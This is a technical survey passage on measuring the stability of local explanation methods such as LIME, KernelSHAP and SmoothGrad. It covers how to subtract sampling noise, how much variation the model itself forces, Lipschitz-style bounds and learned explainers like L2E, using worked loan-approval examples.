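Changes in an explanation can also be compared with the explainer's own noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME attributions change when numerical features such as age are grouped into bins. It judges each method against that method's own noise floor instead of a common cut-off. With three bins, LIME's attribution for age changed more than its noise could explain, a finding specific to LIME on that model. The median change was 0.0199 for SHAP and 0.0072 for LIME, but a reader could not tell from those two numbers alone whether either change was more than noise.

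## Separating sampling noise from real differences

When a tester compares LIME's explanations of two similar loan applicants, part of the difference is noise from the randomly altered copies of each applicant that LIME generates. Most stability scores count this noise as instability. If the score is a squared distance, the tester can measure the noise and subtract it.

### Splitting the squared distance

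*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) defines the stability score of an explainer as the expected squared distance between the explanation of an input and the explanations of its neighbours. Take a single neighbour $x'$ and an explainer with random draws. Its explanation of $x$ is $e(x) = \mu(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\mu(x)$ is the average over many runs and $\varepsilon$ is the error of this run. For the neighbour, $e(x') = \mu(x') + \varepsilon'$. The squared distance is then

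$$\|e(x) - e(x')\|^2 = \|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|^2 + \|\varepsilon\|^2 + \|\varepsilon'\|^2 + 2\,(\mu(x) - \mu(x'))\cdot(\varepsilon - \varepsilon') - 2\,\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon'.$$

The errors average to zero by definition, so the fourth term vanishes in expectation. The last one vanishes too if the two runs are independent. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e(x) - e(x')\|^2 = \|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|^2 + V(x) + V(x'),$$

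where $V(x)$ is the run variance at $x$, summed over all features.

Suppose the average squared distance between two applicants' explanations is 0.10, and the variance across runs is 0.04 for each applicant. Then 0.08 of the 0.10 is noise, and 0.02 is a real difference between the average explanations. Taking square roots, the explanations appear about 0.32 apart, while their averages are only about 0.14 apart.

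The expected score can't fall below the sum of the two run variances. This supports the remark in *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) that an explainer has to be repeatable before it can be stable.

### Measuring the noise and subtracting it

The tester runs the explainer $R$ times on each input, with different random seeds, and computes the mean explanation $\bar e$ and the sample variance $s^2$ at each. Averaging $R$ runs divides the variance by $R$, so the estimate of the real difference is

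$$\|\bar e(x) - \bar e(x')\|^2 - \frac{s^2(x)}{R} - \frac{s^2(x')}{R}.$$

With ten runs per applicant, the expected squared distance between the means is 0.028, and the correction is 0.008. Subtracting 0.008 from the measured squared distance between the means gives a more reliable estimate than subtracting 0.08 from a single noisy comparison. The estimate can be negative when the real difference is small. A tester who averages over many pairs should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards.

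The correction above assumes that the two inputs use different seeds. If they share a seed, LIME may switch off the same features in the same order for both, and their errors will tend to be positively correlated. The term $-2\,\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon'$ then no longer averages to zero, and the score usually falls even though the explainer is as noisy as before. Sharing a seed can still be a sensible way to compare two inputs, but it doesn't reflect what happens when two applicants get their explanations from separate runs.

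Top-K overlap and scores based on a maximum don't split into a sum like this. For these scores, the tester can compute the same score between repeated runs on one input and use it as a reference. If two runs on the same photograph have an overlap of 0.4, the same overlap between two similar photographs is no evidence that their explanations really differ. For a maximum, the reference has to cover as many comparisons as the neighbour test does.

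It isn't safe to borrow a noise estimate from another study, because the noise can vary widely between datasets. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) ran LIME and KernelSHAP with ten seeds on ten cases from each of 22 datasets of business-process records. They scored how closely the selected features agreed between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a neural network, LIME scored between 0.28 and 0.96 depending on the dataset. KernelSHAP scored between 0.23 and 1.0 on the ten datasets where it did not run out of memory.

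Noise also varies between inputs, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found substantial variation between runs even for high-confidence predictions. The variance estimate should therefore use the same inputs and sampling budget as the test. For example, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measured its noise floor using 1,500 samples for KernelSHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

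In some studies, sampling noise is negligible. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from different models rather than different inputs. It reports a variance of 0.145 between models and 0.007 between KernelSHAP runs on one model, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain.

### Raising the sample size until the score settles

Run variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Quadrupling the samples in the loan example would cut the two variances from 0.04 to 0.01 each and the raw score from 0.10 to 0.04, while the corrected score would stay at 0.02. If the corrected score also changes, the average explanation depends on the sample size, and subtracting the variance can't fix that. The tester should then keep raising the sample size until the corrected score stops changing.

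*S-LIME* (2021) automates part of this. It uses a hypothesis test to decide whether LIME has enough copies to choose its features reliably and, if not, draws more. This can take a lot of extra computation.

Theory offers little help in choosing the number of copies in advance. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's explanation of an image settles as the number of copies grows, but the number that guarantees this contains the factor $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Such bounds are sufficient, but they can be far larger than necessary. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, needed far fewer samples than its theory predicted.

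Repeated runs show only the variation caused by random sampling. S-LIME cites earlier work that identifies the choice of parameters and variability in the black-box model as two further sources of uncertainty in LIME. A parameter that stays fixed across runs doesn't add to the variance between them, even if it strongly affects the explanation.

### Why LIME is so noisy on images

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's poor repeatability on images to its distance weights. LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability, so a typical copy of an image with 20 patches keeps about ten. At the default kernel width of 0.25, such a copy gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy missing a single patch gets only about $10^{-7}$, and 1,000 random copies have only about a 2% chance of including one with at least that weight.

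These weights then compete with a regulariser. For images, LIME fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|v\|^2$ on the coefficients $v$, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. In the simplest case, with one coefficient, the penalty multiplies the fitted value by

$$\frac{W}{W + \lambda},$$

where $W$ is the combined weight of the copies. If 200 copies each had a weight of 1, the coefficient would lose about 0.5% of its value. But if every one of 1,000 copies lacks at least two patches, $W$ is at most about $10^{-11}$, and the penalty shrinks the coefficient almost to zero.

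LIME still ranks these tiny coefficients. Each additional missing patch divides a copy's weight by nearly nine million, so the few copies that happen to have the fewest missing patches determine the order. A different random seed produces different copies, and so a different ranking.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each, mainly using the image classifier ResNet18. They fixed the division into patches, so only the sampling could change the explanation. At the default width, the overlap between seeds in LIME's top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies. Removing the distance weights made LIME more repeatable at small widths, while removing only the penalty helped little. The tiny weights are therefore the underlying cause, since a regression with almost no weight on its data is unstable even without the penalty.

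They fix this by building the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and counts every copy equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. In the experiments, it was stable with 200 to 400 copies, as was GLIME-Gauss, which adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches.

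The result for GLIME-Binomial at the default width should be treated with caution. By the formula, each patch stays in place with a probability of about 0.9999999, so for an image with 20 patches, the chance that any of 1,000 copies differs from the original is about 0.2%. A regression on identical copies cannot learn which patch matters, but it may well return the same uninformative answer every time. The published scores are consistent with this. With 1,024 copies, GLIME-Binomial's overlap is 0.998 at a width of 0.25 but falls to 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5, where the copies vary much more. GLIME-Gauss is a more convincing remedy because its copies always vary and its overlap is about 0.91 at every width, but it explains the model's behaviour in a different neighbourhood from LIME's.

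The diagnosis also depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, the same kernel would give a weight of about 0.25 to a copy with half its features removed, so the regulariser would have far less influence.

### How much of a ranking to trust

Noise does not affect a whole explanation equally. Income may come first in every run while the features in fourth and fifth place keep swapping. Conti, Parafita and Brando propose a measure for this, called k-stability, in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and rank the features by their means. The distance between two features with distributions $p$ and $q$ is

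$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The value $k$ is the length of the longest top part of the ranking in which every pair of features is at least 0.9 apart.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this requires their means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose an applicant's mean attributions are 0.60 for income, 0.50 for debt and 0.45 for age, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. Income and debt are far enough apart (distance 0.95), but debt and age are not (0.75), so $k$ is 2.

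The top two features can still change between runs. The definition never compares the last feature inside the trusted part with the first one outside it, and in some runs age will rank second instead of debt. An appendix to the paper offers a version for groups, which requires every feature in the group to be well separated from every feature outside it. This version is the better check before computing top-K overlap between neighbours.

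The experiments covered 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. SHAP's trusted part was usually at least as long as LIME's, as these results for a random forest show:

| Dataset | Inputs where SHAP's k was at least LIME's | Inputs where LIME's k was at least SHAP's |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

The rows for Heart Disease and Mobile add up to more than 100% because of ties. The pattern was similar for a support vector machine, a decision tree and logistic regression. On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's attributions were the same in every run up to numerical precision, so its win there shows only that the sampling budget was large enough to remove the noise, not that SHAP had found features with clearly different effects.

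The paper acknowledges that an explainer can reach the maximum score with completely wrong attributions, as long as they are distinct and repeatable. A faithful explainer will score low if several features matter about equally. The measure may also count two features as separate when they have the same mean but one is much noisier, even though neither ranks above the other.

### Making KernelSHAP repeatable

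Kelodjou and colleagues attribute the noise in KernelSHAP, which has no distance kernel like LIME's, to the way the method chooses its masks. They sort the masks into layers: masks in layer 1 keep or remove exactly one feature, those in layer 2 exactly two, and so on. All masks in a layer have the same weight, and the lower layers have the heaviest masks.

With 15 features, layer 1 has 30 masks, layer 2 has 210 and layer 3 has 910. Given a budget of 1,200 masks, KernelSHAP uses all of layers 1 and 2. The budget is large enough to include layer 3 as well, but layer 3 has too little weight to meet KernelSHAP's rule for filling a layer. KernelSHAP therefore draws the remaining 960 masks at random from the more than 32,000 in layers 3 to 7, so two runs can use very different samples.

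The alternative, ST-SHAP, fills the layers in order until the budget runs out. In the example, it completes layer 3 and draws only the last 50 masks at random, all from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 1,150, it would draw none at random, so every run would use the same masks. The paper calls this "layer-wise neighbor selection", where a neighbour is one of these masked copies, not another person in the dataset.

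In 20 runs on one input from a dry bean dataset, with a budget of 200, KernelSHAP's lists of four features had an overlap of 0.74. In tests on eight tabular datasets, ST-SHAP's lists had an overlap of 1.0 whenever the budget completed a layer. Its surrogate fitted the model's outputs about as well as KernelSHAP's.

The version that needs the least computation uses only layer 1, which requires two masks per feature. For each feature, it averages what the feature adds on its own and what the prediction loses without it, then spreads any remaining difference equally over all features. Its rankings were often close to those of the exact Shapley values, but the sizes of its attributions sometimes were not. For a random forest on credit-card data, the mean $R^2$ between its attributions and the exact values was 0.02, where 0 is no better than giving every feature the same attribution.

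For example, a model might output 1 if an applicant has a steady income and at least one of two guarantors, and 0 otherwise. It ignores a fourth feature, the applicant's postcode. For someone with a steady income and both guarantors, compared with a reference applicant who has neither income nor guarantors, the exact Shapley values are 0.67 for income, 0.17 for each guarantor and 0 for the postcode. Layer 1 gives 0.625 for income and 0.125 for each of the other three features, so the postcode gets as much credit as a guarantor. These values are the same in every run, so the run variance is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

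The choice of background data, from which KernelSHAP takes its replacement values, raises the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that choosing the data by k-means clustering made repeated explanations very similar, but this similarity did not establish that they agreed with the reference explanation.

### Repeatable explanations that still differ between neighbours

When an explainer makes no random draws, the whole squared distance between two of its explanations is a real difference in its output, and it can be large. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) added noise to inputs and measured how much the explanations varied. Explanations from saliency maps and guided backpropagation, two gradient methods that make no random draws, varied strongly on MNIST digits however small the noise was. They didn't vary at all on Auto MPG, a tabular dataset of car fuel consumption.

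Exact Shapley values can differ substantially between similar inputs. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with an income above 0.51, and anyone else only if their debt is under 0.30. It approves both applicants from the earlier example, A (income 0.50, debt 0.20) and B (income 0.52, debt 0.21). The reference applicant has an income of 0.40 and a debt of 0.50, and the model refuses them. Relative to this reference, A's attributions are 0 for income and 1 for debt, while B's are 0.5 for each. The squared distance between the explanations is 0.5, and the run variance is zero because the values are exact. Both explanations are correct for this model, so repeating the runs or using a larger sample would not bring them closer together.

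## How much variation the model itself forces

In the threshold example, two nearly identical applicants had correct explanations that were far apart. A stability score would penalise the explainer for that distance, even though the bank's model caused it. How far apart correct explanations can be depends on how sharply the model's behaviour changes between the two inputs.

### Inputs on opposite sides of a split

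Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) illustrate the problem in *EXSUM* with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of threshold questions. Their tree first splits at a value of 3 on the second feature. Two inputs that are identical except for values of 2.99 and 3.01 on that feature go down different branches, so the model is likely to use different features for each, and a faithful explainer should then report different features.

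Suppose the feature is years in the current job. A bank's model uses only income for applicants with less than three years in the job, and only debt for everyone else. Applicants C and D have the same high income and the same low debt, but C has 2.99 years in the job and D has 3.01, a difference of about a week. The model approves both. It rejects a reference applicant with one year in the job, low income and high debt.

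An explainer that replaces one feature at a time with its reference value gives all the credit to income for C and to debt for D. Exact Shapley values change less. They also give income all the credit for C, but they split it equally between income and debt for D. This is because some of the queries used to compute them replace D's 3.01 years with the reference applicant's one year, which moves D to the income branch. So how much variation the model forces also depends on what the explainer is meant to measure.

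An appendix to *EXSUM* describes stability as generally in conflict with correctness. That seems too strong, because the two conflict only where the model's reasoning changes between neighbouring inputs. Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to value stability despite the conflict. People use explanations to find patterns that hold for other inputs, and erratic explanations make those patterns harder to find even if every explanation is correct.

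Such a generalisation can fail badly, even in their own data. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high, though a reader might expect them to. A range that covered about 90% of them had to run from −0.01 to 1. If the model is the source of this variation, an explainer that evened out the attributions would only hide it, and someone who needs predictable explanations may need a simpler model.

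The amount of variation can also depend on the prediction. Zhou and colleagues examined LIME explanations of a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For common words such as "the", the range covering 90% of attributions averaged −0.07 to 0.03 when the model judged the questions different, and −0.09 to 0.10 when it judged them the same. They suggest this is because two unrelated questions stay unrelated whichever words LIME removes, while a match depends on every part of both. This is plausible, but they did not separate out LIME's sampling noise.

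### Allowing for changes in the model's behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues object that the 2018 Lipschitz score implicitly assumes that the model behaves alike on an input and its neighbours. This assumption may hold for smooth models, but it often fails. They trained a small neural network on a toy dataset of points arranged in circles, then slightly perturbed some test points. Every perturbed copy kept its predicted class, but the network's internal activations for some copies were far from those for the original point and close to those for points in the other class.

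Their output and representation scores correct one clear unfairness by giving less weight to a change in the explanation when the model's logits or activations have changed too. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a metric with the same aim, Local Surrogate Stability, which penalises explanations that change while the model's behaviour does not.

A comparison of outputs misses the difference between applicants C and D. The model gives both the same output, so the denominator of the output score falls to its minimum and a faithful explainer scores very poorly. The bound in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* misses such differences too, because it assumes that the explanation changes only when the output does.

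Activations may reveal such a switch in a neural network, but not which features the model is using. Suppose a model switches from income to debt, but the explanation switches from age to postcode. The representation score penalizes this wrong explanation no more than a correct one, because it uses only the size of each change.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the relative input score can't exceed the representation score multiplied by a constant, which depends on how fast the model's activations can change with the input. For a neural network trained on the Adult income dataset, these limits were on average 233% higher than the measured scores. A limit more than three times the measured value is of little use for judging a single explainer, although the paper calls the limits tight.

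### How a smooth model limits the variation

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, start from the model instead. They define the astuteness of an explainer as the probability that two close inputs have close explanations:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\Big[\|e(x)-e(x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\|_p \;\Big|\; \|x-x'\|_p \le r\Big].$$

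The tester chooses the radius $r$ and the largest acceptable ratio $\lambda$. An astuteness of 0.95 at $\lambda = 3$ means 95% of the pairs within the radius have a Lipschitz ratio of 3 or less. Unlike the maximum ratio, astuteness doesn't depend on the single worst pair.

They describe the model in the same way. It is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_p \;\Big|\; \|x-x'\|_p \le r\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

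The probability matters because many models have no finite $L$ that works for every pair. A decision tree's output can jump at a split, but most close pairs may lie on the same side of it.

The link to explanations is short. A Shapley value averages the differences between the model's output with a feature and its output without it. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each of those two outputs by at most $L$ times the distance, so it changes the attribution by at most $2L$ times the distance. Combining $d$ attributions into one distance adds a factor of $d^{1/p}$, which gives

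$$\lambda = 2\,d^{1/p} L.$$

The same value applies to explainers that remove one feature at a time. The value for RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that keep the feature, is half as large.

The explanations of applicants A and B in the earlier example had a ratio of 20.6. With two features and Euclidean distance, $\lambda$ is $2.83L$. If the bank's model has an $L$ of 1, exact Shapley values can't have a ratio above 2.83, so most of the 20.6 must come from the explainer. The model could account for all of it only if $L$ were at least 7.3.

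This calculation requires the model to be smooth on masked inputs as well as real ones. C and D pass a smoothness check on real applicants because the model gives them identical outputs. But if the explainer replaces their low debt with the reference applicant's high debt, the model still approves C but refuses D.

For SHAP, Khan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the data distribution also covers masked inputs, and they allow the guaranteed probability to fall below $1-\alpha$. They claim not to need this assumption for explainers that remove one feature at a time, but that looks mistaken, since those explainers also query the model on masked inputs. For RISE, they prove the result only for a model that meets the limit on every close pair. For all three, it is safest to require that the model meet the limit on every close pair, real or masked.

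In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong, a weak and no constraint on $L$. Astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of $\lambda$ when the constraint was strong. They then compared the predicted minimum with the measured astuteness for four kinds of classifier on seven datasets, using SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, a remove-one-feature explainer. The measured value was higher every time, but the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761, so the prediction was often far too low. They set the radius to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as neighbours. The results therefore support the inequality but show little about nearly identical inputs.

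An explainer with a smaller theoretical limit isn't necessarily more stable. RISE's limit is half that of the other two explainers, but it was consistently the least astute of the three in a direct comparison. In another comparison on four datasets, LIME was more astute than SHAP on all four when the model was a neural network, while SHAP was more astute on three when the model was logistic regression. Astuteness is defined on raw attributions, so an explainer that produces smaller numbers has an advantage in any ranking by astuteness.

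Some explainers also add their own jumps. The usual version of LIME for tables can sort numerical values into bins. If one bin ends at 3, the values 2.99 and 3.01 may receive completely different explanations even if the model is perfectly smooth. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, no constraint on the model can make this version of LIME astute. The explainer causes the instability here, although the result looks just like the decision-tree case.

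*Sparks of Explainability* proves a weaker kind of limit for an explainer called EVA. EVA's explanations of neighbouring inputs can't differ by more than $4L(r+r')$, where $r$ is the radius of the region that EVA examines and $r'$ is the largest distance to a neighbour. As $r'$ shrinks to zero, the limit falls only to $4Lr$, so it doesn't rule out a jump between the explanations of almost identical inputs, even when the model is smooth.

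### Gaining stability by blurring

An explainer can also become more stable by describing the model over a wider neighbourhood. SmoothGrad and C-LIME both make noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at these copies, while C-LIME fits an unweighted linear surrogate to the model's outputs and needs no gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* shows that the two methods give the same attributions with unlimited copies, at least for continuous models.

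If the model's gradient never exceeds $G$ in length, the paper's limit for both methods is

$$\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2 \le \frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall in overlapping regions. Spreading the copies more widely increases the overlap, which makes the averages over the two sets more alike. The formula doesn't include the number of features.

However, the constant is too small because one step of the proof loses a factor of 2. For example, the function $f(x)=|x|$ has a gradient of length 1, so the formula gives a limit of $0.5/\sigma$, but SmoothGrad's attribution changes at a rate of about $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. Correcting the step gives a limit of $G/\sigma$, which is still inversely proportional to the width of the neighbourhood.

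Suppose a bank's approval score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between incomes of 0.50 and 0.52, and is flat everywhere else. The largest gradient is 50. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the published formula gives a ratio of 2,500 and the corrected one 5,000. At $\sigma = 0.1$ they give 250 and 500. The attributions themselves, with unlimited copies, are:

| Income | Model's own slope | Attribution, σ = 0.01 | Attribution, σ = 0.1 |
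|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50 | 34.1 | 3.98 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 7.87 | 3.90 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.07 | 3.68 |

The explanation hardly changes between 0.51 and 0.55 with the wider neighbourhood, but changes by 34 with the narrower one. Yet at 0.55, a slightly higher or lower income makes no difference to the score. The wide attribution correctly gives the average slope over a broad range of incomes, but it misleads an applicant who reads it as advice about a small change.

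*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a second limit for SmoothGrad, $2F/\sigma^2$, which holds whatever the model's gradient, as long as its output stays between $-F$ and $F$. In the example $F$ is 1, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the ratio can't exceed 200, which is tighter than the limit of 500 from the corrected formula. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) gives a limit that is also proportional to $1/\sigma$, but it covers changes in the network's weights, so it doesn't apply to similar inputs.

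The experiments with SmoothGrad and C-LIME used wide neighbourhoods. On data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, the researchers scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and, in the main test, also set $\sigma$ to 1. Each explanation therefore averaged over a region about as wide as the whole dataset, while the neighbours were ten times closer, differing by noise of 0.1 on each feature. The largest difference between explanations approached zero as the number of copies grew, which is unsurprising given how much the regions overlapped.

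In a further test, explanations became stable with fewer copies when the neighbourhood was narrower, because the model varies less within a narrow neighbourhood and there is less noise to average out. This does not contradict the formula, which describes the explanation after sampling noise has disappeared.

In *Want robust explanations?*, Jobson (2022) smoothed a random forest before applying LIME, replacing each prediction with the average of 100 predictions on slightly noisy copies of the input. On the Boston housing data, this lowered a Lipschitz-type instability score from 2.78 to 2.60. The improvement is about 6%, on one dataset and without error margins, though Jobson calls it substantial. The resulting explanations also describe the averaged forest rather than the original forest that makes the decisions.

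### What a stable gradient reveals

The gradient at one point is uninformative about an arbitrary differentiable function. Günther and colleagues show that changing the function in a tiny region around that point can produce any gradient there without affecting the function's outputs at the other points in a sample. Knowing how fast the gradient can change helps, but knowing only a limit on the function's steepness doesn't solve the problem.

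They therefore consider an explanation that comes with a radius $r$, a constant $\delta$ and a guarantee that

$$\|e(x)-e(y)\| \le \delta\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of the input. If the model belongs to the differentiable functions whose steepness has a fixed limit, a gradient with this guarantee is always informative.

If the gradient of a loan score with respect to income is 2 and the guarantee has $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5$, raising income by 0.05 must raise the score by between 0.094 and 0.106. If we had no guarantee and knew only that the gradient never exceeds 10 in magnitude, the change could be almost anything between −0.5 and 0.5.

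In the theorem, unlike in this example, "informative" means only that the functions that remain possible are less able to fit random labels (as measured by Rademacher complexity). Any reduction counts, and $\delta$ can be any positive number. With $\delta = 1{,}000$, the guarantee would still be informative in this sense, but it would narrow the possible effect of the same income rise only slightly, to between −0.43 and 0.47.

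For raw gradients, the guarantee is a statement about the model. If the model's slope changes abruptly near the input, the guarantee cannot hold with a small $\delta$. For some kinds of model, even a steady gradient can be uninformative. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it hardly ever changes, but Günther and colleagues show that it is uninformative even for trees of depth 3.

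### Comparing the explainer with the model

A tester with only black-box access can estimate how much variation the model forces by applying the same masks to both inputs. For each mask $z$, the tester replaces the same features with the same reference values in $x$ and $x'$ and compares the two outputs. The largest gap is

$$M(x,x') = \max_z \big|f(x_z)-f(x'_z)\big|.$$

Each exact Shapley value can differ by at most $2M$ between the two inputs. A step in the proof by Khan and colleagues establishes this without assuming smoothness.

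Suppose the debt attributions of A and B still differ by 0.35 after averaging many runs, and the largest gap over the four possible masks is 0.02. The model can account for at most 0.04 of the difference, so the rest comes from the explainer, including any remaining sampling noise. For C and D the largest gap is 1, which occurs when both have the reference applicant's debt, so their explanations may differ. The tester should still check that credit moves from income towards debt, as the outputs indicate, because a large $M$ is also compatible with a wrong change.

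With many features, the tester can't query every mask, and a sample may miss the largest gap, so a small gap in the sample suggests but doesn't prove that the explanations should agree. Each mask must also cover the same features in both inputs. This works for columns in a table and for two slightly different copies of one photograph, but not for two news items with different words. The tester can still remove a word that both items contain, such as "Microsoft", and compare how far the classifier's confidence falls in each.

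## Training one explainer to imitate another across the dataset

When the difference between two explanations isn't due to the model itself, a better explainer can reduce it. L2E tries to do this by running an existing explainer, such as LIME, on thousands of inputs and training a network to imitate its output. Situ and colleagues call the original explainer the teacher and the network the student.

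### How L2E learns from a teacher

The classifier labels the Novell item Sci/Tech, and the teacher gives each word in the item an attribution. L2E stores the text, the predicted label and the attributions together, and does the same for every other training document. It then trains the student, a small Transformer (the type of network behind BERT), to predict the attributions from the text and the label. For a new document, the student needs the classifier's label but no altered copies of the document, and it produces all the attributions in one pass.

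Situ and colleagues convert the attributions into either a ranking or a set of labels, and use that as the training target instead of the attributions themselves. They do this because attributions can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the document, and because people can do a classification task if they know only which words matter.

In the ranking version, let $w_i$ be the teacher's attribution for word $i$ and $v_i$ the student's score. The loss compares every pair of words:

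$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{v_i}+e^{v_j}}, \qquad k = \arg\max_{k' \in \{i,j\}} |w_{k'}|.$$

In the paper's example, the words of "This is a great movie" have attributions of 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.06, so the student should score "great" above "movie". The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the student scores them 2 and 0, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. The comparison uses absolute values, so a strongly negative word ranks as high as a strongly positive one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the document's length, so Situ and colleagues recommend this version only for short texts.

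The other version gives each word one of five labels: high positive, low positive, neutral, low negative or high negative. The boundary between high and low is the mean of the document's positive attributions, or of its negative ones. In the example the positive mean is about 0.25, so "great" is high positive and "movie" is low positive. If $h(w_i)$ is the label of word $i$ and $g_i(x,\hat y)$ is the student's probability for each label, given the text $x$ and the predicted class $\hat y$, the loss is

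$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_i \log \Pr\big(h(w_i) \mid g_i(x,\hat y)\big).$$

The labels hide some of the noise in LIME's attributions from the student. In another run, LIME might give "movie" 0.15 instead of 0.06, and its label would stay the same. But when a word's attribution is close to a boundary between categories, the labels amplify the noise, because a tiny change can move the word into another category.

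### Why imitation can stabilise explanations

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, explain why a student can learn from a noisy teacher. As before, let $\mu(x)$ be the average of the teacher's explanation $e(x)$ over many runs, and $V(x)$ its run variance. For a student $g$ with a squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - e(x)\|^2 = \|g(x) - \mu(x)\|^2 + V(x).$$

The student cannot change $V(x)$, so the best it can do is predict $\mu(x)$. Independent noise slows training but doesn't change what the student ends up learning.

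However, the student learns systematic errors, because they are part of $\mu(x)$. If LIME's regulariser shrinks an attribution in every run, the student will predict the shrunken value.

Covert and colleagues tested this on photographs divided into 196 patches, with one low-sample KernelSHAP run for each training photograph. The student's attributions were about as accurate as those of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the training runs used roughly a tenth as many. The student did poorly with a teacher that had a known bias. With LIME, the student still improved on its teacher, but less easily, because the size of LIME's attributions varies from one input to the next. These tests measured accuracy rather than stability across similar inputs.

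L2E doesn't use a squared loss, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. The labelling loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match how often the teacher assigns each label, so picking the most probable label amounts to a majority vote over the teacher's runs. For a single pair of words, the ranking loss is lowest when the difference in scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the teacher ranks the first word higher. If LIME orders two words at random, $p = 1/2$ and they would get the same score.

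The student's training data usually includes only one teacher run per document, so it can't average several runs on the same text. It has to use the rest of the dataset, averaging over documents in which a word plays a similar role. Suppose the teacher's average attribution for "Windows" is 0.30 in software news and 0.10 in articles about home repairs. A student that separates the two kinds of article can learn both values, but one that doesn't will predict a value in between for both, and its explanations will look more stable than they should.

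Running LIME hundreds of times on one document and averaging the results would remove the noise without any training. Global information makes this unnecessary for new documents, but it can also smooth away differences that appear in every run of the teacher. In the loan example, where noise made up 0.08 of a squared distance of 0.10, a student that had learned $\mu(x)$ exactly would reduce the squared distance to 0.02. Any further reduction would come from smoothing, which might remove one of the teacher's errors or a real change in the model's behaviour.

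### L2E's stability on similar documents

Situ and colleagues tested L2E on news articles (AG News, averaging 38 words), sentences from film reviews (SST, averaging 17 words) and sentences that a classifier judges as grammatical or not (CoLA, averaging 8 words). The classifiers were BERT and two smaller related models. The teachers were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Deep SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing differences from reference texts back through the network.

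For each test document, the paper finds the three most similar test documents and computes the overlap between the lists of important words. These results are for the ranking version, which lists the top 30% of words, with document similarity measured by BERT embeddings. The teacher's score comes first and the student's second. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the scores appear to be percentages.

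| Teacher | AG News | SST | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 7.2 → 9.0 | 4.6 → 8.5 | 15.6 → 21.3 |
| Gradient | 7.2 → 10.4 | 3.9 → 7.4 | 8.6 → 20.8 |
| LRP | 10.2 → 11.2 | 1.1 → 7.8 | 10.9 → 19.5 |
| LIME | 8.2 → 12.4 | 3.0 → 5.0 | 14.0 → 16.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.5 → 12.8 | 2.5 → 2.8 | 19.1 → 18.8 |
| Deep SHAP | 6.7 → 8.7 | 2.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 20.8 |
| Random words | 6.2 | 3.7 | 9.3 |

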